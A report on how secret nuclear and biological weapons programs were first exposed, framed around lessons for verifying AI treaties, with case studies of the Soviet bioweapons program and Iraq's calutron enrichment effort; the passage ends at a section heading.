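# How secret weapons programs were first exposed: insiders, technical intelligence, inspections and confessions

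## What it means to be the first to reveal a secret weapons program

Governments have made nuclear and biological weapons in secret since the 1940s, and since the 1970s some have broken treaties by doing so. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, allows nuclear weapons only to the five members that had tested one before 1967. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans all its members from developing or stockpiling biological weapons. Outsiders eventually learned of several secret programs, some from insiders and others from satellites, inspectors or the governments themselves. How often insiders were the first to reveal a program matters now because designers of international agreements on AI want to know how much to expect from employees who report violations. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for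 AI Treaties*, looked to the nuclear record because most of states' ambitious attempts to check on one another have involved nuclear weapons.

### Tip, confirmation and public disclosure

In a hypothetical case, a country starts work on a secret uranium plant. Three years in, one of its engineers travels abroad and describes the plant to a foreign embassy, whose government half believes him and keeps quiet. In the seventh year, reporters use satellite photographs to work out what the site probably is, and publish their findings. In the ninth, international inspectors enter the plant, and a laboratory finds enriched uranium in dust they wiped from a wall.

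The engineer gave the first tip, the earliest information that led an outside government or inspectorate to suspect the program. The reporters made the public disclosure, the first credible public account of it. The inspectors obtained the confirmation, the evidence that turned suspicion into a firm finding. The detection lag, counted from the start of the program, is three, seven or nine years, depending on which of these events ends the count. Advocates of whistleblowers, satellites or inspections could each cite this case in good faith.

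A government may suspect for a decade that another wants a bomb without knowing where it is making the material, so two sound accounts of the same program can seem to contradict each other. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a study by scientific advisers to the US government, concluded that US intelligence had learned of foreign nuclear weapons efforts relatively early in every known case, which leaves out any program that nobody has found. The known cases included Iraq, which had aroused suspicion since the late 1970s. Yet the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), written for the US Congress, recorded that outsiders missed a large part of Iraq's program, including a whole method of enriching uranium that Western agencies had not detected before the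 1991 Gulf War. A first tip should therefore count only if it points to the hidden program and not just to a ruler's ambitions.

### Where the information comes from

An insider is someone with authorized access to a program who knowingly passes information about it to outsiders. A secret can also get out through other sources.

| Source | What it is | An insider's report? |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | An insider who leaves the country or the program and then tells what he or she knows | Yes |
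| Recruited agent | An insider who stays in place and reports secretly to a foreign intelligence service | Yes |
| Exile group relaying insiders | An opposition group abroad that publishes what it attributes to people inside | Only if insiders really supplied it |
| Files taken without consent | Documents, photographs or data that someone copies or steals from a person with access | No |
| Satellite image | A photograph or heat reading from orbit | No |
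| Intercept | A call, message or signal that an intelligence service picks up | No |
| Physical sample | Air, water, soil or dust that a laboratory tests for traces of weapons work | No |
| Interdiction | The stopping and searching of a suspect shipment | No |
| Inspection | A visit by officials with a right to enter | No, unless staff volunteer the truth |
| Accident | A leak, explosion or outbreak that people outside notice | No |
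| Self-declaration | A government's own announcement of a program it had hidden | No |

Stolen files are hard to classify. Intelligence services count them as human intelligence, which covers anything obtained through people, and this is reasonable because somebody had to identify the right official, get close to him and copy his papers. But the official did not tell anyone the secret. His case is evidence of the spy's skill and perhaps of the official's carelessness, whereas the question about AI agreements depends on how often people who know a secret decide to speak. An employee who carries the files out on purpose is an insider, and the files are his proof.

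One source also often leads to another. An agent's report may prompt a government to photograph a valley by satellite or intercept a ship, and the photograph or the cargo is then credited with the discovery. Recording the three stages separately removes only some of this confusion, because governments rarely explain what made them look.

### What outsiders can notice

A secret weapons program needs staff, any of whom might reveal it. The National Academies estimated that even a state with long nuclear experience would need at least several hundred people to produce nuclear weapons from scratch in secret. South Africa's program reportedly employed about 1,000 people in total and never more than 300 at once, not counting the thousands who probably worked in non-secret uranium mining and processing. Managers can limit what each worker knows and lie about the purpose of the work, but this is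 harder where everyone knows that the state must declare all its nuclear work.

Storing finished nuclear weapons takes far fewer people than making them. A building the size of a house can hold hundreds, and detectors can pick up their radiation only within about 100 meters, or less if the owner shields them. The National Academies thought a human source was the surest way to find such a store, though few people would be in a position to report it. Their study also discussed "societal verification", an idea the physicist Joseph Rotblat wrote about in the early 1990s. States would pass laws requiring people to report forbidden work to an international commission and protecting those who do.

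The other clues depend on what the program is making. A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (form of the element) that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995) gives 3 to 5 percent as the level for ordinary power reactors and 20 percent as the minimum for any nuclear explosion, though effective weapons need much more. The National Academies calculate that 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium yields 4 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent and 996 kilograms of waste. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear work, treats 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a first bomb. Producing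 that much at 90 percent enrichment takes more than 6 tons of natural uranium.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A reactor makes it by bombarding uranium-238 with neutrons. A separate chemical plant then dissolves the used fuel and extracts the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. The IAEA's figure for a first bomb is 8 kilograms of plutonium.

A reactor making plutonium is much easier to detect from a distance than a uranium enrichment plant, mainly because of its heat. To make ten times the plutonium needed for a first bomb each year, a reactor must run at about 250 megawatts, roughly the heat output of a small city. That heat has to go into the air or into water, where infrared sensors on satellites can detect it. A plant could enrich uranium for the same number of bombs with about 10,000 gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter isotope from the heavier. It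 would need 10,000 square meters of floor and 300 kilowatts of power, less than one eight-hundredth of the reactor's output. Plenty of ordinary factories and commercial buildings are that size and use that much power. Older enrichment plants, which pushed uranium gas through membranes, were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity, but a state that can get centrifuges has little reason to build one.

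The chemical traces differ almost as much. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very hard to contain because it reacts with almost nothing. A 1999 IAEA study, which the National Academies summarized, estimated that an air sampler could detect a small reprocessing plant from more than 100 kilometers downwind in stable weather. A centrifuge plant making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year would lose between 0.01 grams and 1 gram of it. Twenty-six sampling stations would probably detect a reprocessing plant anywhere in the most likely parts of the Middle East, but they could detect a centrifuge plant in only a tiny fraction of the region.

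Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, hoped to narrow that gap. He told MIT News' *Explained* (2018) that uranium gas leaking from an enrichment plant turns into a distinctive dust, which cheap solar-powered sensors around a country might detect if engineers could make them sensitive enough. He acknowledged obstacles, for instance that a government can freeze the telltale gases out of a reprocessing plant's exhaust. In his earlier review, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), he found that nobody had yet deployed a robust system, and he expected countermeasures to rule out environmental sensing as a long-term basis for verifying agreements.

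Once inspectors can enter a building, they can collect dust from its walls. Laboratories can identify uranium and plutonium in quantities below a billionth of a gram, and no filter stops every particle, so the dust is excellent for confirming a suspicion. It will seldom provide the first tip, because somebody must already know which building to visit.

Purchases abroad can give an earlier warning. Centrifuges and similar machines need specialized parts that are difficult to produce domestically, so supplier records or ship cargo may reveal a program even if its plant is nearly invisible to satellites.

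A biological weapons program leaves much less evidence for outsiders to find. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the equipment is sold commercially, industrial microbiologists are easy to hire, and the special containment gear that might look suspicious is not essential. It estimated that producing enough agent for a large arsenal might cost less than $10 million. The cheapest route to one nuclear bomb a year, built openly, cost about $200 million, and a larger clandestine program 10 to 50 times as much. The same fermenter can grow anthrax or the ingredients of a vaccine, and the two plants look the same from above. *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Zakaria and Naik, 2025) adds that a network of small laboratories could now do the work, so watching only the highest-security ones would not be enough.

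In an NPT member without nuclear weapons, by contrast, the existence of an undeclared enrichment plant is itself close to proof of a violation. People who know what the equipment is for are therefore likely to matter more in biology than in nuclear work.

### What inspectors could and could not check

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Until the 1990s they resembled a financial audit. A state declared its nuclear material and the facilities that held it. Inspectors measured the material, compared the totals with operating records, and used surveillance equipment to watch for undeclared removals, but they did not check whether the declaration was complete. The IAEA acknowledged in a 2002 booklet that routine access was generally limited to certain "strategic points" in declared facilities. Inspectors typically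 could not enter even the building next door. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but this was an extraordinary step. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the agency relied on national intelligence services to uncover anything hidden.

The weakness of this arrangement became clear in Iraq, where annual inspections of declared sites had missed almost all of an extensive covert program (Congressional Research Service, 2017). In response, the IAEA's members adopted the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. The protocol is voluntary, but a state that accepts it must describe all its activities connected with nuclear fuel, open any place on a nuclear site to inspectors, and give them access to other locations where related work might be going on. Inspectors can take environmental samples there, normally after at least 24 hours' notice.

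By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, took nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency's strongest finding, the "broader conclusion", is that a state has no undeclared material or activities and has properly used what it declared. The agency reached this conclusion for nine states for 2001. The figure has since risen to 75, with evaluations of another 63 still in progress, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* of June 2026.

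Baker found that the old system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and found no known major failure under the strengthened one. That is encouraging, but it rests on at most a few known attempts to cheat. Even with the protocol, inspectors searching for an undeclared site depend partly on tips that national intelligence agencies choose to share.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members are supposed to exchange annual confidence-building reports, but Zakaria and Naik point out that they have never agreed on what "verification" would mean under the treaty. They are still negotiating, and a working group must finish its recommendations on compliance, verification and other subjects in December 2026, ahead of a 2027 review conference, according to *Risky Business* (2026) by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

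### Seven programs in six countries

Seven secret weapons programs have enough of a public record to ask who or what came first at each stage. Two were biological, in the Soviet Union and Iraq, and five were nuclear, in Iraq, Iran, Syria, Libya and South Africa. Not all of them were illegal. South Africa, for example, built its bombs before it joined the NPT in 1991.

This report counts programs rather than countries because of Iraq, whose nuclear and biological programs needed different specialists and equipment, left different traces and fell under different treaties. If Iraq had a single entry, a source that exposed one program would be credited with exposing both. Counting individual sites would also distort the results by giving Iran, which hid several, more weight than Syria, where the central secret was one reactor. With only seven programs in the count, reclassifying one changes any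 percentage by about 14 points.

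## The Soviet biological weapons program: an accident, rumors and a defector

The Soviet Union began work on germ weapons in 1928. At the end of 1971, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a paper for the US Congress. A few months later, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The program became illegal when the treaty took effect in March 1975, but it continued. Its planners wanted to use genetic engineering, then a new technique, to make bacteria and viruses hardier, deadlier and resistant to antibiotics and vaccines.

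Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) puts the workforce at about 65,000 people. About 30,000 worked for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that the government created in 1973. Many of its institutes also made medicines and veterinary products, which they could truthfully cite when asked about their work. About 15,000 more people worked for the Ministry of Defense, and about 10,000 worked on crop and livestock diseases for the Ministry of Agriculture.

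Most of these people could not have exposed the program. Smithson describes four levels of clearance. Newcomers studied subjects such as how a virus causes disease. At the second level, managers told them that the work would defend the country against an American germ weapons program, and only at the third did they learn that it was offensive. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 employees had clearance for offensive work. The defection rate therefore depends heavily on whether it counts all 65,000 employees or only those who knew what they were working on. Those who knew and objected had no free press or independent legislature to turn to. The KGB, the security service, spied on them constantly, and only a handful of the most trusted could travel abroad.

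### Suspicions before 1979

Western knowledge of the program began with prisoners of war. After Germany invaded in 1941, its intelligence officers questioned captured Soviet soldiers, some of whom had worked at military facilities in peacetime. Two of the officers came into American custody in 1945 and passed on what they had learned. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, judges that some of this information was wrong but much of it was worthwhile. The German files identified Vozrozhdeniye Island as a test site for germ weapons.

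The island was the program's main open-air test site, and American analysts had photographs of it from 1957. The photographs showed towers, a building or two at each of five test areas, and the sort of security a military site would have. Yet as late as 1965 the analysts would not call it a biological test site, Smithson recounts, because the test grids looked small and ill-defined beside those at American and Soviet chemical proving grounds and there was no sophisticated airstrip. Lexow and Hoptman wrote in a CIA journal article, *The Enigma Of Soviet BW* (1965), that the whole question remained open for lack of information.

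By 1969 US intelligence had concluded that Soviet scientists were studying how to make germs more virulent and keep them alive in the air. It also believed that the Soviet military was skeptical of such weapons, a judgment that the 1971 decision soon made out of date. The British press reported in September 1975, six months after the treaty took effect, that the Russians were suspected of violating it, and in June 1976 that six plants were under suspicion.

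Before 1979, Western agencies suspected particular sites but had little evidence that would have persuaded a doubter. Air samples had revealed the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, but a properly working germ laboratory releases nothing comparable. Analysts also couldn't infer much from the research itself. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) acknowledged in a 1986 booklet that weapons designers and public health researchers both need to know how infectious a germ is and how it behaves in the air.

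### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 maintenance staff at Compound 19, a military installation in the city of Sverdlovsk, failed to replace a vent filter. Anthrax spores escaped and drifted over the neighborhood downwind. At least 68 people died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified US documents. Soviet officials told local doctors that the victims had eaten contaminated meat.

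The news reached the West six months later, in October 1979, when a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with ties to Soviet émigrés printed a short item, with almost no details, reporting that a germ accident had killed thousands. The same month, an émigré told the CIA that 40 to 60 people had died in May after an accident at a biological warfare institute in Sverdlovsk. The CIA treated a weapons accident as only one possible explanation. Its analysts thought it would be surprising if the Soviets were handling a germ for which they had no effective vaccine or antidote.

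Early in 1980 the Frankfurt paper added that an explosion in April 1979 had released anthrax from a secret military site, and large West German and British newspapers took up the story. US analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and learned that the defense minister, Dmitriy Ustinov, had visited the city. The US government had therefore held some of the evidence for months before a rumor prompted anyone to look for it.

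Most of the human sources had treated the sick or talked to people who had. A DIA report of March 1980 relied on four Soviet informants, Smithson writes. The most useful was a physician who had compared notes with colleagues and realized that the symptoms did not fit anthrax from food or from a cut in the skin. Seven or eight military reservists who had been inside the compound died of anthrax of the lungs within hours of reaching a hospital. The physician provided good evidence about the patients, but nothing suggests that he or the other informants had authorized access to the weapons program, so they do not count as insiders here.

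In March 1980, the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* gave the US agencies' joint view. It traced the outbreak to an accident at a military facility that had "long been suspected" of research on biological warfare agents. The committee inferred from the number of victims that more anthrax had escaped than vaccine work or other peaceful research would require. It rejected several innocent explanations, including a badly run vaccine program, and concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active biological warfare program at the site.

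The State Department dissented. It accepted that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but saw no adequate evidence of current production. Its caution about the Sverdlovsk facility now looks reasonable, because the Soviets had to stop making anthrax there after the accident and built a replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The majority was right that the Soviet Union was still producing biological weapons but may have been wrong that it was doing so at Sverdlovsk.

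*US rejects Soviet anthrax claim* (Beecher, 1980) reported that by the end of that month the Carter administration had decided to reject the contaminated-meat story outright.

### Matthew Meselson's doubts

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime advocate of a ban on biological weapons, to examine its evidence. He was not convinced. Most of the reports from human sources were second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors. An American professor who spoke fluent Russian had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time and had noticed nothing unusual.

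People had gone on dying for nearly two months, which seemed too long if they had all inhaled spores on one day. US analysts therefore proposed two waves of deaths, the first from inhaling spores and the second from eating meat from contaminated cattle. Meselson also questioned this explanation, because eating infected meat can cause intestinal anthrax and he saw no sign of it in the intelligence reports. If the sources had missed that, he doubted they could be trusted on how the outbreak began.

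He had further reason for suspicion because the same agencies were accusing Soviet allies of spraying a fungal poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, eventually found that charge unsubstantiated. Other scientists pointed out that the treaty allows defensive research, so even a confirmed leak from Compound 19 would not prove a violation.

The agencies replied that innocent explanations did not fit Soviet behavior. The army had handled the outbreak almost alone, and officials had concealed what the disease was. Moscow said so many victims were men because the head of a household gets the largest portion of meat and because heavy drinking had left many men with ulcers or gastritis. The CIA attacked this explanation in 1988. But foreigners could not enter Sverdlovsk, so they could not check either account.

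For most of the 1980s, those who doubted the US accusations fared well in public debate. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) called the US evidence on both yellow rain and Sverdlovsk "largely discredited". In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present their case in three American cities and called the Soviet explanation, tainted meat, "completely plausible". In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported that explanation.

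Meselson got into Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In June 1992 his team examined preserved tissue from between the victims' lungs and found the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. On a second visit, in August 1993, they finished mapping where the victims had been. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip running southeast from Compound 19, in line with the wind at the time. Researchers had meanwhile rediscovered studies from the 1950s in which inhaled anthrax took weeks to produce symptoms. A single cloud could therefore explain two months of deaths without the second wave the agencies had proposed. It could also explain the absence of intestinal anthrax, which had troubled Meselson.

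Meselson published these findings in the journal *Science* in November 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak. He had been wrong about what happened, although he was right that the sources were weak. The quantity released remained in dispute. Meselson estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that defensive research might account for. The DIA had put it at up to 10 kilograms, and Smithson gives about 100 grams. Mapping the victims could establish where the anthrax came from, but not why it was being made.

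### What Vladimir Pasechnik added

While visiting France in late October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. He was the director of the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad, one of Biopreparat's main research centers. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) reports that British officials checked his identity and flew him to England within hours.

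The Irish Times obituary *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* credits the defector with first alerting Western intelligence to the extent of the program. Christopher Davis, who joined Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff in 1987 and helped to debrief him, recalled in the Frontline television interview *Dr. Christopher Davis* that British analysts already knew "quite a lot of the bones". By the middle to late 1980s they firmly believed that the Soviet Union had a substantial secret program, but they lacked detail, above all about actual weapons.

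Pasechnik supplied much of it. He described a network of institutes across the Soviet Union that had been developing weapons continuously since the early 1970s behind a civilian front. Its scientists were trying to engineer antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria. Davis said his heart sank when he read the first message about the debriefing, because it described a program that was at least partly strategic. The program included diseases that spread from person to person, such as plague and smallpox, for use against whole populations and not just on the battlefield.

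Pasechnik's account also overturned British and American officials' assumption that a country with nuclear weapons would see no need for biological weapons, Smithson writes. US agencies had been publishing alarming estimates for years, but Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, thought they had little credibility because they "went beyond the evidence too many times". Pasechnik, however, could say what his own institute had done, who had ordered it and why.

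According to Davis, analysts could substantiate their claims only once Pasechnik arrived. Davis had an interest in saying so, having spent two years on the losing side of a public argument. But the two governments' behavior supports his account. After a decade of disputes about Sverdlovsk, the president and the prime minister were ready to confront Moscow over the entire program within months of Pasechnik's arrival.

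### The protest of 1990 and the visits of 1991

Soviet leaders knew what Pasechnik could reveal. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes internal papers that show them preparing for questions. In December 1989 officials decided to keep saying that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was natural. The following month the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation and offering to exchange some information. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict all past claims that the country had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day.

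Accounts differ on when Britain and the United States made their formal protest. Leitenberg puts it in mid-March 1990, and Davis remembers that the two countries' leaders had authorized it by April. Hoffman's documents, which include notes by the deputy foreign minister who received the protest, support May 14. On May 15 Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a highly selective history of the program. On August 1 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had talking points for the US secretary of state that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

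All of this happened in private because American and British leaders did not want to weaken Gorbachev, who was losing his grip on the country, by accusing him in public. They and their officials raised the subject as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, by Leitenberg's count. Pasechnik had given them their best evidence in twenty years, and they used it to ask for an explanation.

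In January 1991 a small American and British team that included Davis spent two weeks visiting four Biopreparat sites: one in Leningrad, two south of Moscow, and Vector, near Novosibirsk. The hosts filled the schedule with speeches, banned video and insisted on taking any photographs themselves. At Obolensk, one of the sites near Moscow, the visitors were shown a large steel chamber where the light supposedly did not work. When a colleague passed Davis a small flashlight, a Soviet official seized his hand and would not let go until an interpreter intervened. Inside, the steel door was covered in dents of the kind explosive tests would leave. The hosts said that workmen had used a hammer on the door because it had not fitted properly.

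At Vector, staff told the visitors that there was no smallpox on the site. The tour then stopped for about an hour, and Davis assumed that the staff were telephoning their superiors to ask how to handle the questions. He left convinced that the buildings were for producing and testing smallpox as a weapon.

### Why the inspectors could not settle it

The visitors knew where to go and, thanks largely to Pasechnik, what to look for. They left more suspicious, but without proof that would have forced the Soviet government to admit anything or satisfied someone like Meselson.

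One reason is that the hosts had months to prepare. Smithson reports that the Politburo approved a plan to admit foreigners only to scrubbed facilities, and that Gorbachev ordered weapons work to resume once the visitors had gone. Staff memorized cover stories and hid whatever they could move. Davis found everything "squeaky clean". Leitenberg notes that Britain's original draft of the treaty provided for inspections and banned research, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions.

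Surprise visits would have helped, though probably not enough, because almost everything in Biopreparat's laboratories had some peaceful use. A defensive program could also use a chamber for testing how germs spread through the air, live smallpox, or a model of how particles drift over a town. Vector's staff presented their model as research on pollution. The treaty bans germs in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a violation depends partly on purpose. Even plague bacteria on a laboratory wall would have proved little, because a vaccine institute might legitimately possess them.

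Pasechnik could testify directly to the purpose of the work, because he knew what orders his institute had received and how its work fitted in with that of other institutes. But a government could dismiss him as a liar, as the Soviet government in effect did. The visits were useful mainly because they tested his account. The chambers were there, the buildings were far more heavily equipped than their supposed work required, and the explanations were absurd. Together, his testimony and the visits made a stronger case than either did alone, though they still fell short of a confession.

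### Yeltsin's admission and Ken Alibek's defection

The confession came from Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about it. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that the Americans had been right about the accident and the treaty. He repeated this publicly in a newspaper interview that May, saying that the laboratories had moved to another region after the accident rather than closing.

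This counts as a self-declaration, though one made under pressure. Leitenberg writes that the United States forced it. Washington and London had been using information from Pasechnik to press Moscow for almost two years, and Russian journalists had been calling for an inquiry into Sverdlovsk since 1990. But Russia's official declaration under the treaty later in 1992 played down what the program had achieved, and Russian diplomats went back to blaming contaminated meat for the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

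Later in 1992 Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected to the United States. He outranked Pasechnik and had seen much more of the program, including its production plants and its plans for war. His memoir, *Biohazard*, describes stockpiles of hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox.

His debriefers did not know how to assess some of this. One army scientist dismissed his account of engineered germs as "sheer fantasy", and attitudes changed only after a veteran of the old American weapons program joined the sessions. Another Biopreparat scientist, Serguei Popov, said US intelligence officials waited eight years after his arrival to debrief him. Truthful insiders can evidently fail to convince their listeners, particularly those who have never worked on anything similar.

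There was still reason to doubt some of Alibek's claims. The CIA and the Pentagon concluded that he had exaggerated how much the Soviets produced. When American experts reached Stepnogorsk in 1995, they found a plant with an estimated capacity of 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days, which made his figures more plausible but did not show that anyone had ever produced that much. There is stronger reason to doubt his claims about missiles. He described intercontinental missiles armed with smallpox and plague, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a biological warhead of that kind.

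### How long detection took

The detection lag can be measured from the end of 1971, when the Soviet Union decided to expand the program, or from March 1975, when the treaty made it illegal.

| Stage | Event | Years from end of 1971 | Years from March 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tip | Émigré reports of a germ accident, October 1979 | About 8 | About 4.5 |
| Public disclosure, early reading | Newspaper accounts of Sverdlovsk, early 1980 | About 8 | About 5 |
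| Confirmation | Pasechnik's defection, October 1989 | About 18 | About 14.5 |
| Public disclosure, late reading | Yeltsin's interview, May 1992 | About 20.5 | About 17 |

The date of the first tip is debatable. It could be September 1975, six months after the treaty took effect, when suspicions reached the British press, but the public record gives little idea of what those suspicions were based on. The reports of October 1979 pointed to a particular place and event and led analysts to evidence they could check.

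Public disclosure has two dates because in 1980 newspapers described one accident, which respected scientists disputed for the next decade, while Yeltsin later admitted to the program itself. Neither disclosure came from an insider. Pasechnik confirmed the program, but the public did not hear about his confirmation for more than two years, and his name did not appear in the British press until The Spectator (1993) published it in January 1993.

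These dates also cover only the part of the program that insiders talked about. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists than from declassified records, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Nearly all of those scientists came from Biopreparat. In his 2006 article, Zilinskas called the Ministry of Defense's part of the program larger and more important, and wrote that nobody from the ministry had yet spoken truthfully about it. Foreign inspectors have never entered the ministry's main biological laboratories.

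## Iraq's nuclear program: missed until the 1991 war

Throughout the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, to check the uranium fuel for its reactors. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were secretly learning to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq had ratified the NPT in 1969, so the program violated the treaty from the start.

The program began after Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha, in June 1981. Jay Davis, an American accelerator expert, served on two of the postwar inspection teams, and David Kay led three. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), they estimated that the program cost $5 billion to $10 billion over the ten years after the bombing and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who seemed to be in charge, told inspectors that Iraq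 had switched from reactors to enrichment because the investment would also benefit ordinary industry. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), Iraq also wanted something harder to bomb. Enrichment plants are far easier to disperse, disguise and harden than a reactor.

The Iraqis tried several methods of enriching uranium at once, including centrifuges. They considered pushing uranium gas through membranes but dropped the idea, partly because they expected the necessary purchases to attract attention. Their largest effort went into electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb.

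### Why the inspectors at Tuwaitha missed it

Routine safeguards did not cover the prototype enrichment machines because the buildings that housed them held no declared nuclear material. The IAEA had the power to request special inspections but had never used it in any country. Davis and Kay found no record that any NPT member had requested a special inspection in Iraq or offered information to justify one.

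The IAEA depended on national intelligence services to find hidden plants, but its directors had a policy of not working with those services. Davis and Kay thought the agency would probably have rejected intelligence about such plants if a government had offered it.

Sharing a site with inspected reactors also had practical advantages for the secret program. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that legal work helps hide illegal work next door, and that the two can share staff, power and guards.

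Iraq cheated on a small scale with its reactor fuel as well. It extracted about 3 grams of plutonium from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. It got another 3 grams by putting uranium into a fuel bundle meant only for display and irradiating it in the Soviet-built reactor. A first bomb would take more than a thousand times as much, but the second method plainly evaded safeguards. Inspectors did not discover the plutonium until August 1991.

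### How electromagnetic separation works

The machine for electromagnetic separation is called a calutron, after the University of California, where physicists invented it. It gives uranium atoms an electric charge and shoots them in a beam through a strong magnetic field, which bends their path into a curve. Uranium-235 is lighter than uranium-238, so it follows a slightly tighter curve. In a machine with a 1.2-meter radius, the size Iraq used for production, the two isotopes land about 1.5 centimeters apart after half a circle, and separate pockets collect them.

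This method separates isotopes very well but very slowly. Iraq designed each beam to carry 150 milliamps, or about 32 grams of uranium a day, of which less than a quarter of a gram is uranium-235. Even with several beams in each machine, a bomb program needs a large hall full of machines, and operators have to stop each one regularly to recover the product. The United States had serious problems scaling up its own calutrons in the 1940s and later turned to other methods.

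That history misled almost everyone. American analysts discounted calutrons as slow and inefficient, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991). But inefficiency mattered less in Iraq, which had cheap electricity, much of it from dams that stood idle for long periods. Iraqi engineers started from unclassified American data and added microprocessors, fiber optics and computer-assisted manufacturing. According to Davis and Kay, these improvements let the machines run more than half the time.

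The method's age also helped Iraq keep it secret. Export controls covered the special steel and carbon fiber for centrifuges, but not the vacuum equipment, electronics and machine tools for calutrons. Iraq's State Electric Establishment ordered the huge iron magnet cores from a European foundry in a crude shape that would not arouse suspicion, and Iraqi plants did the final machining. Davis and Kay left open whether the quantity of these purchases alone should have alerted somebody.

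In *Iraq's calutrons*, the physicist Gsponer (2001) says he concluded in 1979 that Iraq intended to use electromagnetic separation. But he did not write a report on this until 1995, and there is no sign that his conclusion led any government to investigate, so it can't count as the first tip.

### What governments knew before the war

For most of the 1980s, Western governments believed that the Israeli raid had left Iraq's weapons program mostly dormant. Their view changed after about 1987, as Iraqi front companies sought supplies in Europe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Early Western Assessments* describes attempts from mid-1988 or earlier to buy centrifuge parts and know-how in Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands and France. By early 1990 Western analysts were sure that Iraq intended to build a secret centrifuge plant. They thought the program was still at an early stage and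 that Iraq would probably not have a weapon before 1995 without substantial foreign help.

They were right that Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in secret, but they were watching the smaller of its two main efforts. Israel had taken Iraq's ambitions seriously enough to bomb Osirak, but the public record shows little about what Israeli intelligence services believed by 1990. Davis and Kay blamed national intelligence agencies in general for overlooking calutrons and named no exception.

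A more direct clue may have emerged just before the war. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq held foreigners hostage at strategic sites, reportedly including Tuwaitha. Later accounts say laboratories found traces of enriched uranium on the clothing of released hostages. If so, this was probably the first physical evidence of the hidden work. But Davis and Kay do not mention it, and the traces could also have come from the highly enriched reactor fuel that Tuwaitha legitimately held.

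Whatever the tests showed, they had little effect on the plans for the air war. On January 16, 1991, the day before the bombing began, the American planners' master list contained only two nuclear targets, Tuwaitha and a uranium mine at Al Qaim. Inspectors eventually found more than 20 nuclear sites, 16 of which they described as main facilities.

### Tarmiya in plain sight

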